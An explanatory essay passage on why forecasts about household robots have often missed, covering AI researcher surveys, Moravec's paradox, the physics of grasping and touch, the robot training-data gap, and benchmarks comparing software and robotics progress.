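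The running forecast did much better. In April 2026, according to press reports, a humanoid robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in a little over 50 minutes, well ahead of the human record of about 57. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, faster than the men's road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds. The robots ran on a course separated from the human runners, so the exact race in the question has not yet been seen. But the question was about feasibility, and a machine that can hold this speed for 21 km could very likely be made to hold it for five. The researchers of 2016 had forecast 2026, while those of 2022, with six more years of evidence, gave a date that was too late, 2032.

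The Lego forecast of 2016 falls due this year. It looks likely to fail, since "any set" includes models with thousands of tiny parts.

The Putnam is an annual mathematics contest for university students in North America, and its median score is often close to zero. In 2016 the researchers gave AI an even chance of matching its best entrants by 2051. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, on which the best human scored 90. The company arranged the marking itself and let the model use a great deal of computing, so this was not the same as sitting the contest. Even allowing generously for these differences, the forecast was more than two decades too late.

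The laundry forecast has been too early by about five years so far, and the Putnam forecast was too late by about 26. Most of the contrast between physical and mental work in these two forecasts therefore comes from the error about mathematics, and it would still be large if the laundry forecast had been exactly right.

### Six early, six late

Alexander's main result counts against any general tendency to predict too early, because it is about what an unbiased group should produce. Of the milestones forecast in 2016 that he could grade by 2023, six had arrived before the group's median forecast, six had missed it, and the others had arrived roughly when expected.

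If a slip of one year counts as on time, which is the reading that reproduces Alexander's total, six milestones were late, and only one of them, folding laundry, was physical. Three were video games (*StarCraft*, *Angry Birds*, and learning Atari games within 20 minutes), and two were language tasks (translating as well as a fluent amateur and running a telephone banking service). The median forecast for *Angry Birds* was 2020, more than a year before the one for laundry. Both dates passed without a machine that could do the task, but nobody treats the *Angry Birds* miss as proof that forecasts about game-playing computers are always too early.

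A missed forecast for *Angry Birds* may also mean less than one for laundry. A program that beats the best human players would earn its makers very little, and a large laboratory could quite possibly have written one within a year if it had wanted to. In that case the forecast was right under the survey's definition of feasible, though it looks wrong. The same may be true of some of the other games.

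Alexander counts two milestones as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey but as not yet achieved in his table for the 2022 survey: building a 3D model of a scene from a video, and transcribing speech as well as a person. Both are among the six early arrivals, so the stricter grading would change the score to four early and six late. The difference hardly matters with so few milestones, since ten fair coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as four to six about three-quarters of the time. But it shows how much the score depends on who judges whether a machine transcribes speech "as well as a typical human".

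The 2022 forecasts did much worse. By the time Alexander wrote in 2023, nine milestones had arrived before their median dates. No milestone could have been late yet, because the earliest median was 2024, but the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT met five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had predicted that those five would take between four and ten years.

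Some of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. A program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 group put the poker milestone in 2027. If AI researchers did not know about a poker win from three years before, they probably had not studied laundry robots closely before estimating a date for one. Alexander also compared the order in which the 2022 group expected machines to master the tasks with the actual order, and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The researchers were poor at judging which tasks were easy for machines, which is a broader failing than the Jetsons fallacy, an error about physical tasks in particular.

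### Forecasts that keep their distance

Folding laundry was forecast to be about five and a half years away in 2016, and about five years away in 2022. The 5 km race was forecast to be ten years away both times. The predicted dates seem to recede as time passes, which is close to what people mean when they say that the robot maid never gets any nearer.

Many of the other forecasts also moved later. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with those in the later surveys and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. In Alexander's table of 32 tasks, 27 moved later and five earlier. His table is the better count of the tasks researchers dated in 2016, because it gives a 2016 median for each one. Grace and colleagues' 18 tasks are evidently a subset of these.

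Alexander's figures also allow a direct comparison between physical and other tasks. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later. It would have moved six if the researchers had predicted that each task was the same number of years away in both surveys. Laundry moved five and a half years, the race six and Lego one. Twelve of the 32 forecasts moved by five years or more, and ten of those twelve were for non-physical tasks. One of the ten was for answering questions that have no agreed answer. It moved from 2026 to 2032, although ChatGPT could do the task before the end of 2022.

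When people keep predicting that a technology is the same number of years away, their forecasts can turn out too early or too late. If the technology arrives in 2022, a forecast of "about six years" is right if made in 2016 but six years too late if made in 2022. The laundry and chatbot forecasts may have come from the same habit, since the laundry robot has taken longer than the habitual answer and the chatbot took less time.

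Another weakness of comparing the surveys is that mostly different people answered them. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, so a later forecast may reflect new respondents rather than changed minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey that went back to people who had answered in 2016, which is a better way to tell these explanations apart.

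The forecasts moved again in 2023, after a year in which millions of people had started using chatbots. On average, the dates for the 32 repeated tasks came one year closer, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Grace and colleagues tested the change for each task among respondents who had named years, using an average that excludes the most extreme answers. Writing a best-selling novel came about six years closer, and the running race three and a half years closer. The estimate for laundry came two-thirds of a year closer, but the margin of error ran from about three years further away to nearly five years closer, so there may well have been no real change. The estimate for Lego showed no clear change either. Chatbots evidently gave the researchers no clear reason to expect robots to get better at using their hands, although something, perhaps videos of robots running and jumping, had made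 them more hopeful about how well robots would run.

### Truck drivers, surgeons and AI researchers

The questionnaires also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do four whole jobs better and more cheaply than people. These jobs allow a rough comparison between physical and desk work. Truck driving is physical, and surgery requires highly skilled manipulation. A retail salesperson does both physical and desk work, while an AI researcher works almost entirely at a screen.

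The forecasts made in 2022 and 2023 were later than those made in 2016 for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but earlier for AI researchers. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the forecast for AI researchers came about 22 years closer, compared with about six years for surgeons and three and a half for salespeople. The forecast for truck drivers did not detectably change.

This pattern is what one would expect if researchers had started with something like the Jetsons fallacy and were slowly correcting it. They had thought that trucks would be easy to automate and their own work hard, and had then seen self-driving vehicles take longer than promised while programs learned to write code. The correction was still far from complete in 2023, when respondents expected machines to take over all three of the other jobs before AI research. When Grace's team asked them to name an occupation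 that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), health care (56), management (49), and arts, design and media (39). No category of manual work, such as construction, cleaning or repair, made the top five.

People naturally think their own job is harder than other people's, so these answers may reflect professional pride as much as what robots can do. They also can't be scored, because no machine has fully taken over any of these jobs. When a second group gives a later date than the first, that shows only that the two groups disagree. The second group may be the one that is wrong, as happened with the running race.

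The tasks that the team added in 2023 give a different impression. Respondents thought AI would need more than ten years to be able to wire a house, and they gave similarly long forecasts for five other tasks, all in mathematics, science or machine-learning research. But they expected it to be able to build a payment website or adapt an existing language model within five years. The same population that named its own profession among the last to be automated also rated an electrician's work about as hard to automate as writing a publishable research paper. Those answers fit an awareness of Moravec's paradox better than they fit the fallacy.

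### Forecasts about AI since 2023

More recent scoring has focused on software, and most of it finds that progress was faster than forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a year or less in Todd's estimate. What they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, and he concludes that even his own numbers for the end of 2026 were too low.

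FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. *how 2025 ai forecasts fared so far* looks back at a survey that asked people to predict the best score AI would reach on these problems by the end of 2025. Among those who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the median prediction was already too low by the end of 2024, when OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 24%.

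These results provide a point of comparison for forecasts about robots. A robot that arrives three years later than forecast seems very late if chatbots all arrive three years early. The same delay would have seemed ordinary in the 1960s and 1970s, when many forecasts about machine intelligence were also too early.

### Why the failures are easier to remember

Three physical tasks are too few to show a bias. Even if forecasters were unbiased, and each event had an even chance of arriving after its median forecast, all three would be late one time in eight. So far, one is late, one arrived on time and the third is due by the end of the year. Only folding laundry is housework, and the running race doesn't involve handling objects. The best survey of AI researchers therefore contains only one scorable forecast from 2016 about the ordinary tasks that the Jetsons fallacy concerns.

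Larger studies have not filled the gap. Albright's experts gave poor grades to forecasts by Kahn and Wiener on subjects as varied as hibernation and nuclear excavation. A wrong date for either is not evidence about forecasts of everyday tasks such as dishwashing.

The impression that people are always wrong about household robots must then come largely from which examples are remembered. Suppose that writers in some year made 40 forecasts about household machines, and that 20 of the machines arrived after their forecast dates and 20 before. A journalist who later looks for amusing failures will easily find the late machines, because a promised robot butler makes a good picture. The early machines don't make a story, because once a machine is in the shops, hardly anyone looks up who thought it would take longer. If later writers repeat 18 of the 20 late cases and two of the 20 early ones,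 their readers will see 20 forecasts of which 90% were too hopeful, although the original 40 were evenly split.

For software, people now tend to remember the forecasts that were too pessimistic. Chatbots surprised most of the public, so people like to retell the forecasts that dismissed them. Alexander notes that journalists called ChatGPT "shocking", although the researchers of 2016 had forecast that AI would write good school essays in 2023. Few people remember that forecast because it was right, and few remember that the same group expected a champion *Angry Birds* program by 2020. These selective memories make it seem that people in the past expected too much of robots and too little of computers. Some did, as the talks at Caltech in 1975 illustrate, but the surveys also contain plenty of forecasts that expected too little of robots or too much of computers.

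The remedy is to publish a list of predictions in advance and score all of it. Rodney Brooks published such a list on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every New Year since. Many of his dates take the form "not earlier than". He wrote that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, would not appear in a laboratory before 2026, as an expensive product before 2030 or as an affordable one before 2035. He expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040. A "not earlier than" prediction can fail only if the robot comes sooner, so these predictions can show that Brooks was too cautious but not that he was too hopeful. His forecasts for the home won't be fully tested until the late 2030s. The 2022 survey's date for folding laundry comes next year.

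## Why are everyday actions hard for machines?

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to "adult level performance" at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. Other AI researchers of the 1980s, including Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, made much the same observation, which is now called Moravec's paradox.

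Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the difficulty of everyday actions came as a shock. By 1965, programs could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play checkers well. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers, and the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, if they succeeded at all. About twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

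### Evolution and computing power

Moravec argues that natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to see and move very well, because animals have depended on both abilities for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They consider it difficult because it takes effort, and they overlook the difficulty of picking up a cup because everyone can do it. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which show only when a person concentrates hard enough to calm the water. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 places, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits.

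He also argued that seeing takes far more computation than it seems to. He based his estimate on the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation. The retina has about a million output fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

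1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

The step from retina to brain is much shakier than the rest because it assumes that other brain tissue does about as much computing for its size as the retina. Moravec's own estimate rose a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) says he began in the 1970s with 1 trillion operations per second, based on a rough comparison of switching in brains and circuits. For *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s, he scaled by volume instead and got 100 trillion.

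Moravec's hardware forecasts were close. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have hardware matching the brain in the 2020s. Nvidia sold a graphics card for about $700 in 2017 that could exceed 10 trillion arithmetic operations per second, and one for about $1,600 in 2022 that could do roughly 80 trillion. These are peak figures for a narrow kind of arithmetic, so they overstate the chips' general performance.

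Moravec's robot forecasts were too optimistic. He thought a billion operations per second would be enough for the first "universal robots", which he expected between about 2000 and 2010. Some would clean bathrooms, and others would cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Ordinary personal computers had roughly that much power early in the 2000s, but no such robot followed. He expected robots that could reason like people to come last, between 2030 and 2040. Moravec knew that physical tasks were hard for machines, but he still committed the Jetsons fallacy and expected machines to do them soon, because he thought he knew what was missing and when it would arrive.

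In a published debate (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that some AI researchers blamed slow progress in their fields on the amount of knowledge they had to encode. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect machines to improve in step with computing power. For household robots, Hanson's doubt has held up better than Moravec's timetable.

### Clearing a table

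A person can clear the table after dinner while holding a conversation. If a napkin covers half a fork, and a bowl stands on a plate with a spoon trapped between them, the person sees a whole fork and a stack that has to be taken apart from the top, without noticing any reasoning. A robot's camera supplies only a grid of coloured dots. The robot policy has to determine which dots belong to the same object, guess the shape of the hidden parts and infer what is resting on what. A trained network may go straight from the picture to a movement without listing any of this, but the bowl will still fall if the network gets the stack wrong.

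Robots have extra trouble locating drinking glasses. Many robots measure distance by projecting infrared light and detecting its reflection. Clear glass lets most of the light through and reflects some of it in other directions, so the camera may measure the distance to the table behind the glass or get no reading at all. Comparing images from two ordinary cameras also works poorly, because the glass mostly shows a bent image of the background. People use small cues, such as highlights and the line of the rim, and they know what glasses look like. A neural network can learn those cues from enough pictures, but it then estimates the position of the surface instead of measuring it.

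Next, the robot must choose a grasp. People choose one that suits their next movement, taking a mug by the handle to drink from it and often by the rim to stack it. A robot has to find a hand position where its fingers fit between the neighbouring objects, its arm can reach without hitting anything, and the object it holds will not slip or swing round.

Friction determines whether the object slips. A tumbler with some water in it might weigh 300 grams, so gravity pulls it down with a force of about 3 newtons. If two fingers press on opposite sides with a force *N* each, friction can hold up to 2*μN*, where *μ* measures how well the surfaces grip each other. With *μ* at 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3 newtons. If the glass is greasy and *μ* falls to 0.2, each must press with at least 7.5 newtons. Pressing much harder than necessary could break a thin glass. A camera doesn't measure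 grease or weight, so the robot has to infer both or find out by lifting. People also do some guessing. Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes research by Roland Johansson of Umeå University in Sweden, who found that people judge what an object is made of, predict the force they will need and quickly adjust if they are wrong.

To put a plate down on a stone counter, a robot must control how hard it presses on contact. Suppose a stiff robot arm gives by only one millimetre for every 100 newtons of load. If the robot's estimate of the counter's height is one millimetre too low, the arm will press the plate into the stone with 100 newtons, about the weight of ten kilograms. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, guesses from videos that robots trained by demonstration are precise to within one to three centimetres. To tolerate such errors,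 they need springy joints or software that limits force. A person's arm yields without thought because sensors in the muscles and tendons constantly register stretch and tension.

Contact is also hard to simulate. A plate whose edge is a millimetre too low may catch on the rack and tip over instead of sliding in, whereas a small error in the speed of a thrown ball only slightly changes where it lands. Even in a simplified model, two objects can be apart, sticking or sliding at each point where they might touch. Ten such points allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and a slight movement can switch the objects from one combination to another. The result also depends on details that are almost impossible to observe, such as exactly which parts of a plate's underside bear its weight.

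The napkin poses a different problem because it can bend anywhere. Six numbers describe where a rigid object is, three for its position and three for its orientation. Even a coarse model of a napkin that tracks a grid of 20 by 20 points needs 1,200 numbers, and folds hide many of the points. The cloth's movement also depends on its weight, stiffness and dampness. Still, soft objects can tolerate imprecise handling. A napkin doesn't break, and a robot that grabs it two centimetres from the intended spot can usually carry it away.

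An object can still slip after a robot has grasped it. If a plate starts to slide, a person tightens their grip before thinking about it. The motor current in a simple gripper indicates roughly how hard the fingers are pressing, but not whether the plate is moving between them. Without touch sensors, the robot may have to rely on its cameras, which can detect the slip only once the plate has visibly moved. The robot's hand may also block the view.

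If a plate falls, a person picks up the pieces, moves the glasses out of the way and carries on. A robot first has to detect that something has gone wrong, which is sometimes easy because fingers that close all the way are holding nothing. Recovering is harder, because the robot's training may not have included a table in that state. A long job gives many chances for such mistakes. Brooks thinks the usual robot policy is poorly suited to them because it goes directly from current sensor readings to the next action, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Some newer systems use one network to pick the next subtask and another to move the arm, so his criticism does not apply equally to all systems.

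### What touch adds

Brooks's best evidence for the importance of touch is a pair of videos from Johansson's laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she tries again with her fingertips numbed by anaesthetic. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn a match the right way round. She eventually lights one, but it takes her about four times as long. She could still see, feel the rest of her hands and sense the forces in her muscles, so the delay came from losing one small part of the sense of touch. But the videos show only one person doing one task, and her eventual success suggests that sight can partly replace touch, though more slowly.

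The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle indentation and help a person feel shape and texture. Others pick up the faint vibrations of an object that is just starting to slip. Robot hands have nothing close to this sensitivity, and most are far simpler in other ways too. Engineers developed the gripper with two parallel jaws in the mid-1960s, and Brooks says it is still the dominant robot hand. He also says nobody has yet built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

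In September 2025, the humanoid robot makers Figure and Tesla were planning to teach their robots manual skills largely from videos of people doing chores. Brooks objects that video doesn't record how hard the hands press. A hand holding a tumbler looks almost the same whether each finger is pressing with 3 newtons or 8, so a network trained on video needs another source of information about force.

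Brooks supports this with a broader argument about machine learning. He says speech recognition, image labelling and chatbots succeeded because engineers first put the data into a suitable form, using techniques people had already developed to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch and play it back. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, because since 2020 researchers have built image networks with much less of the special structure Brooks describes, and these do very well when they have enough pictures. The missing force data is a more serious problem, because extra training on the same videos does not supply it.

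Researchers are trying to collect better data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT attached a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers with their own and feels some of the resistance at the joints, while sensors in the robot hand record what it touches. Brooks calls this a step forward but still a long way from capturing human touch.

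How much touch a robot needs depends on the chore. Holson, who works with Brooks, points out that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts without much wrist force or any feeling in its fingers, because it can pinch, pull and check the result by eye. He has also proposed challenges that any eight-year-old could manage, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand, or hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out and fastening at least one button. A robot that folds towels well may still be far from doing these.

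Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from a solution. Both men have a commercial interest in the question. Nvidia sells computers to robot makers, and Brooks's company builds wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

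### Rules that people cannot state

Programmers once had to write down every rule a robot followed, and for most chores nobody knows the rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell, which the economist David Autor named Polanyi's paradox. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, Autor (2022) writes that computers took over tasks that follow a fixed procedure, such as calculation and some kinds of error-checking, because someone could write the procedure as a program. Other tasks stayed with people because "we don't know 'the rules.'" For example, a child learns to ride a bicycle by trial and error, without studying the physics of gyroscopes, and can't explain afterwards how to do it.

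Clearing a table is also hard to explain precisely. If asked how hard to hold a wet glass, most people would say "firmly, but not too firmly", which is too vague for a programmer to use.

Learning from examples avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to state a rule. In a common method that Holson describes, a person teleoperates a robot through the same 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times. A computer records the camera images and how the person moves the robot, then gradually adjusts a neural network until the network's movements match the person's. This has worked even for tasks with somewhat chaotic steps, such as pulling the corner of a towel to see whether it lies flat.

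Polanyi's paradox can't explain why manual work has been slower to automate than desk work, because it applies to both. Autor's examples include making a compelling argument and recognising a friend in a baby photograph, as well as riding a bicycle. In May 2022 he noted that computers were beginning to do some tasks that have no known rules, and chatbots were soon writing millions of passable arguments. They could learn from examples because the text of an argument contains the whole argument. A recording of someone clearing a table leaves out some of the information the person used, and robot makers have far fewer recordings than chatbot makers have written examples.

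### Objections to the paradox

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it mostly reflects which tasks interest AI researchers. Researchers rarely discuss the thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses. They also rarely discuss the many tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts.

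For example, out of 100 tasks, 25 might be easy for both people and machines, 25 hard for both, 25 easy only for people and 25 easy only for machines. Half of the tasks are then easy for machines, whether they are easy or hard for people, so how easy a task is for people doesn't predict how easy it is for machines. But if the 50 tasks on which people and machines match are left out, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and the paradox seems to hold without exception. *AI Snake Oil Exercises and discussion prompts* (2024), a teaching guide to a book that Narayanan co-wrote, adds that nobody seems to have stated the paradox precisely enough to test it.

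The same objection applies to housework. The chores people still do by hand are, by definition, the ones machines have not taken over. Scrubbing clothes was one of them until households had washing machines. The objection defeats the paradox as a general law about easy and hard tasks, but a greasy drinking glass is still hard for a robot to hold.

Image recognition is the best counterexample to the evolutionary argument. Sight is hundreds of millions of years old, yet computers learned to recognise objects about a decade before they could write a decent school essay. If older skills were harder to copy, the essays should have come first. Recognising images was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until computers improved dramatically in about 2012 and 2013. Narayanan notes that most of the scientific ideas behind this breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before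 *Mind Children*, and that the missing step was running them on graphics chips. That fits Moravec's argument about computing power quite well.

Walking, too, has gone from a standard example of a hard problem to a partial success. Moravec doubted that early robots would use legs, but Honor's humanoid has since run a half-marathon. Engineers can train a robot to run in simulation more easily than they can train it to handle objects, because its body stays the same and its feet meet the ground in much the same way at every step, while a hand keeps meeting new objects. A robot that can run fast on a closed course may still be unsafe in a kitchen. In 2025, Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot because of the danger if it falls.

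Reasoning was never as easy for machines as the paradox implies. The RAND panels expected machine intelligence decades too early, and computers did poorly on Putnam problems until the 2020s. Early reasoning programs worked only in small, closed worlds such as chess or stacking blocks. Moravec knew this, and wrote in 1991 that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no notion of people, diseases or bicycles. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it. Chatbots are evidence against a strong version of that idea, since they learned a great deal of reasoning without handling objects.

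Software can also fail at tasks that people find easy, even when they require no physical action. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) cites tests of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The model came close to human performance at understanding people's intentions but failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children can reportedly do by age three. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so these failures may be out of date.

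### What is left of the paradox

Moravec's paradox holds up best as a warning about introspection. People judge a task's difficulty by the effort they notice, and they notice almost nothing of what their eyes and hands do, so a chore that feels trivial may be very hard to automate, or it may be easy. A skill's evolutionary age isn't enough to predict which, and Moravec's own timetable shows that a count of operations per second isn't either.

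The difficulty of handling objects is better grounded than the paradox, because it comes from friction, hidden surfaces and forces that cameras don't record. These physical causes are also a better guide to which chores will be automated first. Most adults would find both folding a towel and buttoning a shirt easy, but folding the towel should be much easier for a robot because it tolerates errors of a centimetre or two, which would make a button miss its hole.

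## Why has software advanced faster than robotics?

Between February 2025 and May 2026, the length of software tasks that AI models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from one hour of a skilled person's work to at least two working days. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, calls this length a model's "time horizon". In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. A correction in March cut recent values by up to 20%. In May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the longest horizon its tasks can reliably measure.

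AI improved even faster at mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected and slightly smaller set, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

The nearest equivalent for housework is Stanford's BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which teams control a wheeled, two-armed robot in simulated houses. The tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) ranks teams by Q-score, which gives partial credit for the share of a task's goals that the robot achieves. It shows that the 2025 winner completed the whole task in 12.4% of its attempts. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the second-placed team, reports that the 2026 winner did so in 48.2%.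 Between the two contests, the organisers doubled the number of tasks to 100 and shortened the time limit.

| Test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, software tasks | 1 hour in February, 4 to 5 hours in November | At least 16 hours by May |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | About 5% | 97.6% |
| BEHAVIOR, winner's Q-score | 0.260 | 0.683 |
| BEHAVIOR, whole tasks the winner finished | 12.4% | 48.2% |

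These measures are not directly comparable, because METR reports a length of time and the others report shares of a fixed list of tasks, but a very rough conversion is possible. People teleoperating the simulated robot to demonstrate the 2026 BEHAVIOR tasks took just under six minutes per task on average. The winning system finished about half of its attempts, so its time horizon is roughly six minutes, less than a hundredth of the figure for software. The real difference is probably larger, because people are quicker with their own hands than when steering a robot. The teams could also train on 200 demonstrations of every task, whereas METR gives models none.

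The household robots did improve quickly, though, and the improvement wasn't simply due to easier new tasks. On the 50 tasks from 2025 alone, He and colleagues' system completed 38.1% of its attempts at the public test scenes, compared with 11.2% for the previous year's winner. Results still varied widely between chores. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cooked a brisket in seven of ten attempts but never succeeded with Brussels sprouts. Its average Q-score for tidying a bathroom was 0.7, but it finished the job in only two of ten attempts.

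All of this happened in simulation, where dropping a plate does no damage. BEHAVIOR therefore gives some idea of how fast housework robots can improve when their developers have the same advantages as software developers.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known explanation for the lag is a shortage of training data. In the Science Robotics editorial *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. He credits Kevin Black of the robot company Physical Intelligence with the conversion from data to time.

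Anyone can check the estimate for text. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an English token averages about three-quarters of a word. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, that gives

15 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words

11.25 trillion words ÷ 240 words per minute ≈ 47 billion minutes

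47 billion minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes per year ≈ 89,000 years

of reading day and night.

The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings. Physical Intelligence had collected a similar amount, roughly 10,000 hours (1.1 years), for its first general model, π0. Goldberg concluded that at current rates, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had.

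His conclusion assumes that robots worldwide will keep recording about one year of data per year. A thousand robots recording round the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in a century, and companies are already recording faster than he assumed. In November 2025 the robot company Generalist said it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data, about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, which nobody outside the company has confirmed, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years.

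Reading time is also an odd unit for comparing text with video. A robot camera might record 30 pictures a second, nearly all of them similar to the one before. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, prefers to compare robot data with the datasets used to train models on pictures as well as text. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* quotes his estimate that robot data is smaller by "between one and two orders of magnitude", meaning 10 to 100 times. Levine's company has an interest in the gap being small enough to close. Still, the choice of unit can evidently change the estimated gap by a factor of a thousand or more.

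The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* is more hopeful. It assumes that a robot takes ten camera pictures a second and that each is worth one useful token. At that rate, one robot would need about 6,300 years to match the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, or 70,000 years after allowing for idle time and dull recordings. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 70 years, which the post reduces to 0.7 years by dividing by ten for simulated data and by ten again for videos of people.

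The last step overstates the amount of data. If every robot-year comes with ten years of simulation and ten years of video, the total is 21 years of data, not 100, and the fleet needs about 3.3 years. According to the post, the three kinds of data may not be interchangeable. If simulation and video can't replace any robot data, the fleet needs 70 years again. So the estimate depends heavily on whether simulation and video can replace recordings from real robots.

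### Copying, testing and scoring

Software's lead is only partly due to having more data. *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem* (Rodchenko, Noy and Scherrer, 2025) listed robotics among the fields where more data was working well. It described reliable reasoning as a much harder case, and nearly all the experts consulted blamed the design of the models and learning algorithms rather than a lack of data. Yet less than two years later, AI had solved almost all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while robots still had trouble with Brussels sprouts.

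AI was improving at mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the answers, as Rodchenko and colleagues pointed out. A model can write a thousand versions of a program, test them all and learn from the ones that pass, which provides new training data that nobody had to write. This doesn't explain everything that chatbots can do, since no program can reliably grade an essay. Chatbots learned to write essays mainly from the enormous quantity of human writing. A household robot has neither a large stock of recordings to learn from nor an automatic way to check whether the frying pan is clean.

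A robot policy is as easy to copy as any other file, but each copy needs a robot to run on and somewhere to work. A company that wants to try 1,000 versions of a program can rent more computers, but to try a robot policy in 1,000 kitchens at once, it has to find the kitchens and put a robot in each one.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show what simulation saves. Their team won BEHAVIOR in 2025 and came ninth in 2026. A full test of 1,000 attempts took about 20 hours on eight rented machines and cost about $300, and the team ran around 9,000 attempts over the whole competition. One real robot would need 146 hours for the same 1,000 attempts if it used all the time allowed, which averages nearly nine minutes per attempt. After each attempt, somebody would have to put the food back in the fridge and the dirt back on the floor,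 whereas the simulator restores a scene in about ten seconds. Somebody would also have to repair the robot whenever it broke.

Simulated housework doesn't run especially fast, however. Each of the team's simulators ran at less than a fifth of real speed, and six sharing one graphics card together produced slightly more than an hour of simulated time per hour. Walking takes much less computation to simulate, and Figure says it generated years of simulated walking in a few hours. For housework, simulation is useful mainly because developers can run many copies, reset them quickly and score them automatically.

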